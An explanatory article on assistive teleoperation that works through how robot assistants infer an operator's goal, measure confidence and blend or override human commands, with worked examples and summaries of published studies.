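# How far an assisting machine should override its human operator: weighing human input against machine prediction

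## The problem: a noisy command and a machine that guesses the aim

In teleoperation, a person controls a machine to do work that is too distant, dangerous or small to do by hand. The operator moves a joystick, presses keys or guides a handle, and a robot arm, vehicle or instrument makes the corresponding movement. In assistive teleoperation, a computer estimates what the operator is trying to do and uses that estimate to alter the movement, sometimes slightly and sometimes entirely. Engineers disagree about how much the computer should intervene.

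A person in a powered wheelchair might use the chair's joystick to steer a robot arm toward one of two objects on a table, a mug or a box. The joystick has two axes, forward-back and left-right. The arm needs six independent motions to bring its hand to any position at any angle, and a seventh to open and close the gripper. Because the joystick can command only two motions at once, the software divides the seven into at least four groups, called modes, and the person presses a button to switch between them.

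Switching modes wastes time even with a better joystick. In *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching*, Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa studied an arm with a three-axis stick, which needs only three modes. Six able-bodied people used it to dial a telephone, pour water and unscrew a jar. On average they spent 17.4% of their time changing modes while the arm stood still, and they were no quicker at switching after more than a hundred switches. Three people who used such an arm every day at home described the same trouble, and said basic tasks such as eating took so many separate movements that they often gave up and left them to a caregiver.

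Executing commands literally is slow and prone to error. The operator's hand may tremble or push the stick at a slant, and in direct teleoperation, which is control with no assistance, the robot arm reproduces those errors.

A computer that can see the table might finish the reach by itself, since there are only two things to reach for, but it has to guess which one the person wants and how to pick it up. The person also knows things that the computer may not. Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, give the example of an arm that should move more carefully near a glass of water than near a box of tissues. Guessing gets harder as the table fills up. According to Walker, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Explicit-Input Assistance for Teleoperation in Clutter*, wrong or quickly changing guesses confuse operators or lead them to move unnaturally to signal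 what they want.

The machine could instead ask the operator for the goal. Walker and colleagues do roughly that, with an interface through which the operator states it. But guessing the goal from movement is often quicker, and it lets the operator switch to another object or grip partway through without stopping to announce the change.

### Blending and takeover

The operator input is what the person commands at a given moment, here a deflection of the stick. The prediction is the machine's estimate of the person's goal, together with the action the machine would take to achieve it. Arbitration is the rule that determines what the arm does when the input and the prediction differ.

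Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, proposed a single formula that covers most such rules:

executed command = (1 − α) × operator input + α × machine's action

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the machine's share of control. Some papers use α for the human's share, so their α is one minus the α used here. In blending, the machine executes the weighted average. In a takeover, α jumps to 1 and the machine has full control. Dragan and Srinivasa write the formula for the arm's next position, but both candidate positions are steps from the arm's current position, so the formula works equally well for velocities.

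Suppose the mug is 40 centimetres straight ahead of the gripper, and the box is also 40 centimetres away but 37 degrees to the right. The person pushes the stick to command 6 centimetres per second rightwards and 8 forwards. The machine predicts that the person wants the mug, so its action would be 0 rightwards and 10 forwards. With α = 0.5, the arm combines half of each velocity: 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3 rightwards, and 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9 forwards. The arm therefore heads 18 degrees to the right of the mug.

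Whether this helps depends on what the person wants, which the formula leaves out. If they want the mug and the rightward push was a slip, blending has halved the error, but if they want the box, blending has made a correct input worse.

| Machine's share α | Executed velocity, cm/s (right, forward) | Error if the person wants the mug | Error if the person wants the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (direct teleoperation) | 6, 8 | 37° | 0° |
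| 0.25 | 4.5, 8.5 | 28° | 9° |
| 0.5 | 3, 9 | 18° | 18° |
| 0.75 | 1.5, 9.5 | 9° | 28° |
| 1 (takeover) | 0, 10 | 0° | 37° |

The column for the mug shows the benefit of blending: when the prediction is correct, the person can steer less accurately and still arrive. The column for the box shows the drawback, which is greater than the angles indicate because the person will resist the machine's pull. Suppose the machine keeps pulling towards the mug at α = 0.5, and the stick can command at most 10 centimetres per second. The person must then push 74 degrees to the right, nearly sideways, to hold a straight course for the box. This is the sort of unnatural movement that Walker and colleagues describe. Under a permanent takeover, no push would get the person to the box.

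α need not be constant. It can depend on the distance to the target or the nearest obstacle, or on a switch that the operator holds. Some systems leave the operator in control until the gripper is close to an object, then take over to complete the grasp. Others steer away from obstacles by blending a fixed amount of repulsion into every command.

A single α usually governs every direction of movement, but it doesn't have to. Bowman and Zhang, in *Dimension-Specific Shared Autonomy for Handling Disagreement in Telemanipulation*, argue that a single value overrides the person too much in some directions and helps too little in others, so they set the share separately for each. A person reaching for the mug may steer well enough and need help only in turning the wrist. An assembly system from 2000, which Dragan and Srinivasa cite, already divided control this way. The robot fully controlled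 a cylinder's orientation while the person inserted it into a socket.

### Unwanted help and missing help

Direct teleoperation (α = 0 everywhere) and full autonomy (α = 1 everywhere) are the two ends of a range. An assistant anywhere on this range can over-assist, by giving help the person does not want, or under-assist, by withholding help the person needs. With a fixed α, reducing one error increases the other. The middle row of the table is a bad compromise, 18 degrees off whichever object the person has in mind.

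The solution is to let α vary with how good the prediction seems to be. This requires a confidence, the machine's estimate of the probability that its prediction is right. Giving the machine a large share is easier to justify when the confidence is 0.9, after a long straight movement towards the mug, than when it is 0.5 and the movement has barely begun. The estimate's usefulness depends on its calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the prediction is right. A machine that reports 0.9 but is right only six times in ten will override people far too often.

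Two designers with the same predictor and the same confidence can still choose very different rules. Timid assistance keeps the machine's share small even when confidence is high, so it tends to leave out help the operator needs. It might cap α at 0.3, however clear the aim. Aggressive assistance gives the machine a large share even when confidence is modest, so it tends to give help the operator doesn't want. It might take over completely as soon as confidence passes 0.4.

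Dragan and Srinivasa deliberately chose to study aggressiveness rather than autonomy. Autonomy is how much the machine does, while aggressiveness is how much it does at a given level of confidence. An aggressive assistant that cannot predict the aim may leave the operator alone for most of a task, while a timid one nudges throughout. The two may do a similar average share of the work but feel very different to use.

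### From radioactive material to "shared autonomy"

The field began in nuclear laboratories. Raymond Goertz, an engineer at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, developed remote manipulators from the 1940s on. The first kind had a separate switch for each motion. Goertz recalled in *Human Factors in Design of Remote-Handling Equipment* that it was slow and that operators worked it by trial and error. He then built pairs of linked arms, in which one arm behind the radiation shield copied the movements of another that the operator held. He estimated that these were about ten times as fast for most laboratory work. Measurements at the Aerospace Medical Laboratory showed that remote handling still took 6 to 10 times as long as handling by hand. Goertz thought even this figure was too favorable, because the tests included only jobs that the manipulator could do.

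Dragan and Srinivasa count Goertz's manipulators, described in 1963, among the first examples of assistive teleoperation because they could turn a crank from imprecise input. This probably involved little prediction. Goertz stressed that an arm must yield readily when it turns a crank, and if the arm yields, the crank's circular path can correct errors in the operator's hand movement.

Space travel added the problem of delay. A signal takes more than a second to reach the Moon and as long to return, so an operator on Earth has to make a small movement, stop, and wait to see what it did. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed putting a computer-controlled unit at the far end that could make limited decisions under supervision from Earth. In this arrangement, called supervisory control, the person sends goals and the machine works out the movements. Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues (2016) note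 in *Telerobotics* that Mars rovers work the same way because their signals take minutes. Sheridan pointed out another advantage in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, which is that a machine on the spot can react faster than a distant person when a collision is near or an object starts to slip.

In supervisory control, the person sets goals and leaves the details to the machine, which avoids most moment-to-moment disagreement. In shared control, the person keeps operating the controls, so the disagreement returns. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, a survey by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, traces the term "shared control" to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s. The first systems observed the operator's inputs, inferred the intended task and adjusted the action to fit it, as in the example of the mug and the box. Engineers distinguished shared control from traded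 control, in which person and machine take turns.

Virtual fixtures, which Louis Rosenberg introduced in the early 1990s, are a more modest kind of help: software guides that constrain motion much as a ruler constrains a pencil. French nuclear engineers equipped their MA 23 manipulator with similar software jigs and virtual walls. A fixture that guides the hand along a line fits the blending formula. The machine's action is the part of the operator's input that runs along the line, and α is the stiffness of the guide. At α = 1 the hand cannot leave the line, and at α = 0.5 it strays half as far as the person pushes it. If the designer has set the line in advance, the machine does not need to guess where the person is going, but a line set for the mug does not help someone who wants the box.

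"Shared autonomy" came into use at about the same time, in connection with ROTEX, a German robot that flew on the space shuttle *Columbia* in 1993. The round trip for commands and pictures took 6 to 7 seconds, so the robot made fine corrections itself, using its own sensors. Some later authors have tried to reserve "shared control" for systems in which the person sets the level of autonomy and "shared autonomy" for systems that adjust it automatically. The distinction has not held, and Hagenow and colleagues use the terms interchangeably, as many of the early papers did.

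Their survey found 195 papers on the subject from 2020 to 2024 in three leading robotics venues. Arms and other aids for people with disabilities were the most common application, with 49 papers, and 32 papers used some form of input blending. Forty-one of the papers had fewer than two participants, which usually means no user study, and the median among studies with more than two participants was 10. A preference or time saving found in a single experiment of that size is weak evidence about operators in general.

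### Two findings that point in opposite directions

By about 2011 researchers had begun to compare more and less autonomous assistance, and two of the comparisons seemed to contradict each other. In *Assisted Teleoperation Strategies for Aggressively Controlling a Robot Arm with 2D Input*, You and Hauser (2011) found that near-full autonomy worked best. Novices who indicated a target with a mouse and left the route to a motion planner finished twice as fast as those using any other method, and rated the system highly. In *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, Kim, Hazlett-Knudsen and colleagues (2012) studied people with spinal cord injuries who used a real arm, and found that an autonomous mode cut their effort substantially without a matching rise in satisfaction. An earlier report on that work by Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance,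 and Satisfaction*, found somewhat higher satisfaction with the manual mode, whose users had liked being in charge.

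## Theory: turning the machine's confidence into a share of control

Dragan and Srinivasa thought two factors left out of both studies might explain why You and Hauser's results disagreed with those of Kim and colleagues: whether the machine had predicted correctly, and how hard the task was for the person. They proposed that the machine's share of control should depend on its confidence in its prediction. Their longer account, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), concludes that the share should also depend on confidence in the user, meaning how easily the person could do the task alone.

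A designer who follows this proposal has to choose a method for predicting the goal, a measure of confidence, and a curve that converts confidence into α.

### Inferring the goal from the movement

The simplest method picks whichever object is closest to the gripper. It uses only the gripper's current position, so it fails when a person reaches past one object to get to another. Suppose the mug now stands 24 centimetres straight ahead of the gripper, and the box is 60 centimetres away and 37 degrees to the right. The person wants the box and steers straight for it. After 15 centimetres, the gripper is 15 centimetres from the mug and 45 from the box, so the machine predicts the mug, and it keeps doing so until the gripper has covered 37 of the 60 centimetres.

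Dragan and Srinivasa's second method uses the path so far. It assumes that people tend to take efficient routes, though not perfectly efficient ones. Every path to a goal has a cost, such as its length, and costlier paths are less likely:

P(path | goal) ∝ exp(−cost)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Each extra unit of cost makes a path about 2.7 times less likely. Bayes' rule then converts the probability of a path given a goal into the probability of a goal given the path, which is what the machine needs:

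P(goal | path) ∝ P(path | goal) × P(goal)

Here P(goal) is the probability of the goal before the person moved. With no other information, the mug and the box each get 0.5.

The person is only partway there, so the machine must also allow for the ways they might finish. Adding up every possible route takes too long for an arm with many joints. Dragan and Srinivasa instead use an approximation that relies on the cheapest route, and for simple costs it reduces to this:

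P(goal | path) ∝ exp(−detour) × P(goal)

detour = cost so far + cheapest cost of finishing − cheapest cost from the start

The last term keeps the machine from favouring a goal merely because it is near. Someone on the best route to an object has a detour of zero, however far away it is. If the person's path so far is a wasteful way to reach the mug, they probably do not want it.

In the example, let the cost be length, at one unit for every 3 centimetres:

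| | Mug | Box |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered so far | 15 cm | 15 cm |
| Shortest way to finish | 15 cm | 45 cm |
| Shortest way from the start | 24 cm | 60 cm |
| Detour | 6 cm | 0 cm |
| exp(−detour) | 0.135 | 1 |
| Probability | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The machine now predicts the box, a quarter of the way there.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the path method and the nearest-object method on recorded movements from eight people. The path method identified the right object for significantly more of each movement, but the test favoured it because the target was always the farther of two objects. If the target had been the nearer one, the nearest-object method would usually have been right throughout the movement. They estimated that a fair mix of near and far targets would raise the nearest-object method's success rate by almost 0.5, and that the path method would still do better.

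The path method has weaknesses too. If two objects lie in a straight line from the start, it cannot tell which one the person wants until the gripper reaches the first, and a slight wobble makes it favour the farther one. It also needs a realistic way of scoring paths. Some of the eight people moved the robot one joint at a time, which is a sensible way to simplify the job, but a program that scores paths by length counts those movements as detours.

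People also change their minds, so the program in Jain and Argall's *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics* (2018) updates its probabilities throughout the reach and allows, at every update, a 10% chance that the person has switched goals. This makes older evidence count for less over time. If the box has a probability of 0.88, for example, the next update starts from 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.80, before any new evidence comes in. The full version uses both the gripper's closeness to each object and how well the joystick's direction agrees with the direction the machine would take.

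Jain and Argall first asked 12 novices to watch a robot arm replay 30 recorded reaches and name the object it was heading for. The scenes held two to four objects, and in eight reaches the arm changed target partway. The novices found this hard and often said they were not sure. The full program was right more of the time than they were. The path method rarely gave an uncertain result, so it was both right and wrong more often than the observers. The nearest-object method gave uncertain results until nearly the end of most reaches, so it made the fewest correct predictions and also the fewest wrong ones.

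The same novices then drove the arm themselves. When they switched goals, the path method often gave a high probability to the wrong object, and the full program did significantly better. They finished faster and changed joystick modes less often with the full program's help than without it. Practice may account for some of that gain, since everyone completed the unassisted trials first.

### Measuring confidence

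Dragan and Srinivasa's simplest measure of confidence uses the distance d to the predicted goal:

c = max(0, 1 − d/D)

D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. In the example, the gripper is 15 centimetres from the mug. If D is 60 centimetres, c = 1 − 15/60 = 0.75, so the machine's confidence is fairly high even though its prediction is wrong.

One measure of the machine's confidence is the probability of the most likely goal, which in the example is 0.88, for the box. Jain and Argall instead use the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely goals, here 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. With more than two objects on the table, the gap can vary while the top probability stays the same. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05 give a gap of 0.05, while 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give 0.25. A third measure, entropy, takes account of every goal's probability. It is zero when one goal is certain and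 highest when all are equally likely. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) describes a system that infers the goal from motion and gaze and uses entropy to adjust the machine's share of control. People retrieved objects faster and along shorter paths with it than with the comparison systems.

These measures concern only whether the machine has found the right goal. A machine can know that the person wants the mug and still miss it, because its camera has misjudged the mug's position or its joints are slightly out of alignment. Li, Bowman and Zhang (2020), in *A General Arbitration Model for Robust Human-Robot Shared Control*, therefore multiply two numbers:

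α = confidence in the goal × confidence in the machine's own accuracy

If confidence in the goal is 0.9 and confidence in accuracy is 0.5, α is their product, 0.45. Confidence in the goal rises as the gripper gets closer, but confidence in accuracy falls because a 2-centimetre error that hardly matters from 40 centimetres away ruins the final approach. A graph of α against distance is therefore bell-shaped, with its peak in the middle of the movement.

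In simulations, Li and colleagues had an arm approach six bolts with a screwdriver. They made the machine aim at the wrong bolt for up to 10 seconds and misplaced its targets by up to 10 centimetres. They compared the bell with one rule that raises α near the target and another that lowers it. Once the targets were misplaced, the rising rule left the arm stuck at the wrong spot and succeeded less than 20% of the time. The bell had the best success rate, sometimes tied, in all 36 combinations of errors. The falling rule was faster when errors were small, but the bell was faster in 22 of the 36. The bell's advantage seems to come largely from interfering less. By Li and colleagues' measure, in most conditions it moved the arm towards the target less than the other rules did and agreed more with the operator's input.

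### From confidence to α

An arbitration curve gives a value of α for every level of confidence. Jain and Argall's is fairly timid. The machine gives no help until c reaches 0.3. Its share then rises in a straight line to 0.7 at c = 0.9 and stays there, so the person always keeps at least 30% of the control. Between the two thresholds,

α = 0.7 × (c − 0.3) / 0.6

(The printed formula omits the subtraction of 0.3, without which the line would exceed the cap.) On an aggressive curve, α might jump from 0 to 1 as soon as c passes 0.4. At c = 0.5, α is 0.23 on the timid curve and 1 on the aggressive one. At c = 0.35, the timid curve gives the higher value, 0.06 compared with 0.

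Applying both curves to the example, 15 centimetres into the reach for the box, gives:

| Measure of confidence | Predicted goal | c | Timid α | Aggressive α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, D = 60 cm | mug | 0.75 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Probability of the top goal | box | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1 |
| Gap between the top two goals | box | 0.76 | 0.54 | 1 |

The aggressive curve is the best choice here with a path-based confidence measure but the worst with the distance measure, because the machine then gets full control and moves the arm to the mug. So a designer cannot judge a curve without knowing which confidence measure it uses.

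Waiting for high confidence also delays help. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, tested predict-then-act assistance, which helps only once the machine's confidence in a single goal reaches a threshold. People used a robot arm to spear one of three bites of food on a plate. The machine took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its threshold and helped for only 31% of the time. Users said that help mattered most early in the movement, when they were lining up the fork and getting near the food.

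### Can the operator get stuck?

Two commands can cancel out. If the person pushes left at 5 centimetres per second, the machine's action is 5 to the right and α is 0.5, the arm stands still. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that the person can always end such a standstill with some other input, apart from one exception. Let u be the operator input and p the machine's action, both as velocities. The person is trapped only if, for every u except zero,

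p = −ku and α = 1/(k + 1), where k is zero or more

Putting these into the blending formula gives ku/(k + 1) − ku/(k + 1) = 0, so the arm does not move. Only this kind of cancellation can trap the person, because an input that leaves α at 0 moves the arm as commanded, and any other input moves the arm unless the machine's action opposes it with exactly the strength needed to cancel it in the blend.

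To meet that condition with k above zero, the machine would have to reverse its action each time the person changed direction. Dragan and Srinivasa call this behaviour adversarial. A machine that pulls towards a fixed object does not do this, so a sideways push will get the arm moving.

The case k = 0 is more ordinary. Here p = 0 and α = 1, so the machine has full control and its action is to stay where it is. This happens when an assistant takes over completely and then reaches a slightly misplaced target. The arm that stuck in Li and colleagues' simulations appears to be such a case, or very close to one. Capping α below 1, as Jain and Argall do, rules out k = 0.

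The theorem is also limited to a single step, and it guarantees only that the arm can move, not that it will get where the person wants.

### When confidence is too high

The probability of 0.88 for the box depended on an arbitrary choice of one unit of cost for every 3 centimetres. At one unit per centimetre, the same movement would give 0.998. The choice amounts to an assumption about how straight the operator can steer, so the machine will be overconfident if its designer overestimates the operator's precision, and calibrating it better requires data.

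Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle (2026), in *When to Act*, measured the problem in a neural network that predicts a person's next action. They want to use it in a device that steadies the movements of people with tremor or poor coordination. Their data covered the gaze, hands and surroundings of 32 people as they cooked. From two seconds of data ending half a second before each action, the network chose among 21 categories, such as cutting or pouring. It was right about 40% of the time, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 40 percentage points. Since the network was overconfident, its typical confidence must have been near 80%.

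They then corrected the confidence using separate data. Dividing all the network's scores by one fitted number cut the average difference to 0.07. Fitting a rising curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy cut it to 0.04. The network still predicted correctly only about 40% of the time, but its confidence now reflected that.

Good calibration gives a threshold a definite meaning. Suppose a device acts only when its confidence is at least τ, and otherwise just follows the user. If confidence in those cases is never off by more than ε, then

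share of correct actions ≥ τ − ε

This holds because the cases that pass the threshold have an average confidence of at least τ, and their accuracy can be at most ε lower. With τ = 0.8 and ε = 0.04, at least 76% of the device's actions would be correct. But Gaus and colleagues' figure of 0.04 is an average over all cases, and the guarantee needs a limit on the error among cases above the threshold, so a designer would have to check that error separately.

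When Gaus and colleagues replayed the recordings through a simulated device with a threshold of 0.5, calibration raised the share of correct actions from 0.62 to 0.80, an improvement of 29% rather than the 47% they report. The calibrated device also acted less than half as often, which explains part of the gain. Nobody has yet worn the device with this system running. The cooks in the recordings moved smoothly, and tremor could upset the calibration, so Gaus and colleagues suggest recalibrating for each patient.

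### When the machine's own motion counts as evidence

The distance covered so far was the same in both columns of the detour table, so it doesn't affect the comparison. In this form, the path method effectively uses only the starting point and the current position. Javdani and colleagues point out that this shortcut fails once the machine is helping, because the machine may have moved the gripper to its current position.

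Suppose an aggressive assistant starts with even odds, happens to choose the mug, and drives 12 centimetres towards it while the person does nothing. Because the gripper is now off the direct route to the box, the formula gives the mug a probability of 0.73. After 18 centimetres the probability is 0.83, even though the person has supplied no information. Distance-based confidence has the same flaw, since every centimetre towards the predicted goal raises c no matter who caused the movement.

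Javdani and colleagues address this by counting only the operator's inputs. At each moment, the program calculates how likely the operator's push would be, from the arm's current position, if they wanted the mug and if they wanted the box. It multiplies these probabilities over time for each object. If the operator does nothing, the odds stay even.

This removes the machine's motion from the evidence, but the motion still affects how the person steers. Dragan and Srinivasa found that people steered less precisely with an aggressive assistant, which made their goals harder to predict. A few followed the arm without noticing that it was leading. Their inputs would support whatever goal the machine had chosen, even under Javdani and colleagues' method. Most errors are easier to catch, because people who see the arm heading for the wrong object quickly push against it. Dragan and Srinivasa observed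 that pushing back lowers the machine's confidence and returns control to the person. They suggested that machines could learn from such reactions, or make small movements to provoke an informative one.

### When the goal is not on the list

Probabilities over a list of goals add up to 1 even if the person wants something that isn't on it. Suppose the person heads straight for a phone 37 degrees to the left, which the machine does not know about. After 15 centimetres, the path is a 6-centimetre detour for the mug and a 12.6-centimetre detour for the box. Neither goal fits the movement well, but the mug fits much better than the box, so the formula gives the mug a probability of 0.90. That is higher than the 0.88 the box received when the person was heading for it. Calibrating on reaches for the mug and the box would not reveal the problem.

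Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, reproduced this with a simulated arm. As the arm moved directly towards an unlisted goal, the probability of one of the listed goals quickly rose to 1. Any rule that set α from that probability would have taken control from the person.

Their solution is to measure how well each goal explains the movement in absolute terms, without comparing it to the other goals:

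confidence = (time steps × dimensions of movement) / (2 × (detour + a constant))

Small steering errors add up over time, so the formula tolerates a larger detour later in the movement. The machine's share is then

α = 1 − 1/confidence, or 0 if confidence is below 1

A confidence of 4 gives α = 0.75. If no goal on the list reaches a confidence of 1, the person has full control. The machine can then ask for demonstrations of the new task, work out a cost function that fits them, and add the task to its list.

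Eleven people tested the system by steering the simulated arm with a keyboard. For a listed goal, it did about as well as ordinary blending and better than no assistance. For an unlisted goal and an unlisted pouring task, it led to less error and fewer key presses than ordinary blending. Its results there were practically the same as those of direct teleoperation, as they should be when the system returns control. After five demonstrations of each task, people pressed fewer keys than they did unassisted, and the benefit was clearer in the harder pouring task. Ordinary blending produced the smoothest motion in the pouring task, but apparently only because it pulled people to the wrong place and kept them from pouring.

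Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that the method could mistake very noisy input towards a listed goal for a new task. This is a serious limitation for assistive robots, because someone with a strong tremor might lose help when they need it. Most of the 11 participants had a technical background, and none used a physical robot arm.

*SARI* (Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, 2022) does without the initial list. Its system learns from repetition, on the grounds that people who live with a robot arm do the same things every day. One network infers the task from the current movement, and a second imitates what the person did on earlier occasions. A third compares the latest input with past ones, and its output sets α. Familiar behavior gives the machine a large share of control, and unfamiliar behavior returns control to the person. To avoid the feedback problem, Jonnavittula and colleagues leave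 the machine's actions out of the data it uses to infer the task, but they include the arm's positions, which the machine's help affects.

They also worked out how far wrong the arm could end up. In their model, the person steers towards a new goal while the machine pulls towards an old one, each more gently as the arm gets closer. If the machine mistakes the new task for the old one, the arm settles where the two balance, at a distance of

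error = α × distance between the old goal and the new one

With α capped at 0.7 and a cup 10 centimetres from its usual place, the arm stops 7 centimetres short. A real person would probably notice and push harder. When the new goal is far from the old one, the inputs look unfamiliar, so α falls and the error shrinks. The worst case is a new goal close to an old one. Sloppy past demonstrations worsen the problem, because more of the person's current inputs will resemble them.

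Ten people used the system on a real robot arm. With familiar objects, it saved about as much effort as an assistant that had a list of goals. When one user tried to open a drawer that was not on the list, the assistant with the list took the goal to be a notepad beside the drawer. The user kept steering towards the drawer while the machine pulled towards the notepad, and they deadlocked. Jonnavittula and colleagues present this as an illustration, so it does not show how often such deadlocks occur. Their system gave little help with the drawer at first, but after six repetitions it significantly reduced the time people spent steering. In tests with simulated operators, its accuracy held steady as it learned up to 20 objects to reach for, but declined as it learned up to eight kitchen skills, such as stabbing fruit and pushing a bowl.

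The program in *GUIDER* (2026) instead builds its own set of candidates from what the robot's sensors detect. It updates their probabilities as the gripper moves and refines them using the feasibility of each grasp. This should help with a phone that nobody listed, though not with an unlisted action such as pouring.

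## Theory: why averaging two commands can fail, and what could replace it

The rules described so far set α in different ways, but nearly all then average the two commands. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, argued that averaging is itself the problem, because the average of two safe commands can be dangerous.

### Two safe routes and a collision

Suppose a person is driving a powered wheelchair towards a pillar. The chair gets past if its centre stays at least 50 centimetres from the pillar's centre. The person steers to pass 70 centimetres to the left, while the machine has planned a slightly shorter route that passes 60 centimetres to the right. Either route is safe. Counting left as negative, the blend passes the pillar at

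position = (1 − α) × (−70) + α × 60 = 130α − 70

At α = 0.5 this is 5 centimetres left of the pillar's centre, so the chair hits the pillar, as it does for every α between about 0.15 and 0.92. Below that range the person gets little help, and above it the machine overrides a route that had nothing wrong with it. A better prediction of the goal would not solve this, because the machine may already be right that the person wants the door beyond the pillar, with only the routes differing.

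The calculation treats both routes as fixed. A machine that replans many times a second might detect the chair drifting left and switch to the left-hand route in time. This is more likely at α = 0.3 than at 0.5, where the chair hardly drifts.

### Blending as a special case

Trautman's alternative is to look for the most probable combination of the operator's intended path, the machine's path and the paths of other people nearby. The model multiplies three factors:

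P(all paths) ∝ agreement × P(operator's path) × P(machine's path and other people's paths)

The operator's inputs so far determine the second factor. The third is high for efficient routes that avoid collisions. The agreement factor shrinks as the machine's path departs from the operator's:

agreement = exp(−(operator's path − machine's path)² / 2γ)

A small γ keeps the machine close to the operator's input, and a large γ lets it deviate more. The chair follows the machine's path from the selected combination.

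Two simplifications turn this model into ordinary blending. The designer takes the operator's command, h, literally, as exactly what the operator wants. The designer also reduces the machine's options to a single best plan, m, with a bell curve of variance σ around it. The probability of a position x is then proportional to

exp(−(x − h)² / 2γ) × exp(−(x − m)² / 2σ)

This is highest where (x − h)²/γ + (x − m)²/σ is lowest, and setting the slope to zero gives

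x = σ/(σ + γ) × h + γ/(σ + γ) × m

This is the blending formula with α = γ/(σ + γ). If σ = 100 and γ = 300, in square centimetres, the human's weight is 100/400 = 0.25 and the machine's is 0.75. In the pillar example, x = 0.25 × (−70) + 0.75 × 60 = 27.5, which causes a collision.

Now suppose the machine keeps a second plan, which passes 60 centimetres to the left. It gives this plan a probability of 0.4, and the right-hand plan 0.6. The operator's command changes those odds:

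weight of a route = P(route) × exp(−(distance from the command)² / 2(γ + σ))

The left-hand route is 10 centimetres from the command and the right-hand route is 130, so the left-hand route is nearly 900 million times more probable. (The ratio is this large because the bell curve has thin tails, and it is no guide to how sure anyone should be.) Averaging the command with the left-hand route, with the machine's weight still at 0.75, gives 0.25 × (−70) + 0.75 × (−60) = −62.5, so the chair passes safely on the side the person chose.

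A person who steers straight at the pillar is a harder case. Both routes are equally far from the command, so the machine's preference for the right determines which side it takes. The average is 0.75 × 60 = 45 centimetres, which is 5 centimetres too close. Trautman's remedy is to treat the command as a noisy reading of what the person wants. If that noise has a variance of 300, the command's weight falls to 100/700, or 0.14, and the chair passes at 51 centimetres, which barely clears the pillar. This works only if the bell curve around each safe route is narrow enough.

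### What the proof establishes

Trautman proves that blending is suboptimal when the operator's or the machine's probabilities have more than one peak, whichever measure of agreement the designer uses. Suboptimal here means that the blend is not the most probable combination of paths under the model. The proof shows this only in general, although the theorem's wording suggests that it always holds. Trautman accepts that blending gives the best answer when the operator and the machine happen to prefer neighbouring paths, but regards this as the exception when there are several routes. It may well be usual on an uncluttered table, where one direct reach is clearly best. The proof does not show how often averaging causes a collision, and Trautman ran no experiments.

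Trautman also objects that many systems count the operator's inputs twice, once in predicting the goal and again in the average. If a person's hand slips towards the box, the slip makes the box seem a more likely goal and also enters the average directly. A designer could reduce the operator's weight to compensate, but he sees no principled way to choose the reduction. He proposes drawing several guesses at the operator's intended path, planning for each, and weighting each plan by the probability of its guess. With enough guesses, this gives the same answer as the full model.

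The case for blending is practical. Javdani and colleagues repeat Trautman's warning about catastrophic failure, but they also say blending is popular because it is simple, needs little computation and works well in use. It takes a few multiplications per command, whereas the full model needs probabilities for whole paths, including those of every passer-by. A designer worried about hitting the pillar can also add a check that rejects any averaged command leading to a collision. The machine then needs an alternative action, and choosing a good one brings back much of the work that blending avoids.

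Ezeh, Trautman and colleagues later built a practical version of the probabilistic model for smart wheelchairs and tested it in a simulator. Their reason was that linear blending offers no theoretical guarantee of safety.

### Helping with several goals at once

Javdani and colleagues' alternative to predict-then-act assistance keeps a probability for every goal and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost:

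Q(b, u, a) = Σ b(g) Q_g(x, u, a)

Here x is the arm's position, u is the operator's input, a is a possible machine action, and b(g) is the probability that the operator wants goal g. If g is the goal, Q_g is the cost of taking action a now and then finishing in the best way. The sum runs over all goals.

The formula contains no α. The machine receives the operator's input first, then chooses its own action, and the arm carries out both together. The machine can therefore evaluate the movement the arm will make, whereas a blending system picks its action separately and never evaluates the average.

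Take the original table again, with the mug 40 centimetres straight ahead and the box 40 centimetres away at 37 degrees to the right. The person has not moved yet, so each has a probability of 0.5. The machine moves at 10 centimetres per second, and the cost is the total time in seconds:

| Machine's action for the next second | Total time if the goal is the mug | Total time if the goal is the box | Expected time |
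|---|---|---|---|
| Stay still | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Move towards the mug | 4.00 | 4.26 | 4.13 |
| Move towards the box | 4.26 | 4.00 | 4.13 |
| Move between them | 4.07 | 4.07 | 4.07 |

The best action is to move forward between the two objects, which saves nearly a second whichever one the person wants. A rule that sets α from the gap between the two probabilities would give no help, because the gap is zero. The advantage of moving forward depends on where the gripper is. If it were halfway along the line from the mug to the box, moving towards one would mean moving away from the other, and the machine would have to wait until one became more likely.

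In the arm that Javdani and colleagues built, the cost was constant far from an object and fell steadily to zero close to it. The machine therefore helped less near the end of a reach, which let people adjust the final grasp. The cost function ignored collisions, so the method would steer around Trautman's pillar only if a designer added the pillar to the function. Javdani and colleagues suggest that adding obstacles might improve performance. Even without this change, people in their user studies reached their goals faster than with blending.

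### The cost of assuming that the answer is about to arrive

Finding the best action is much harder than it looks from the table. The machine would have to account for how the operator's response to each action would change its estimate of the goal, and therefore its next action, through to the end of the task. This is a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem in which something important is hidden, here the operator's goal. Solving it exactly is generally infeasible for an arm that can be in any position.

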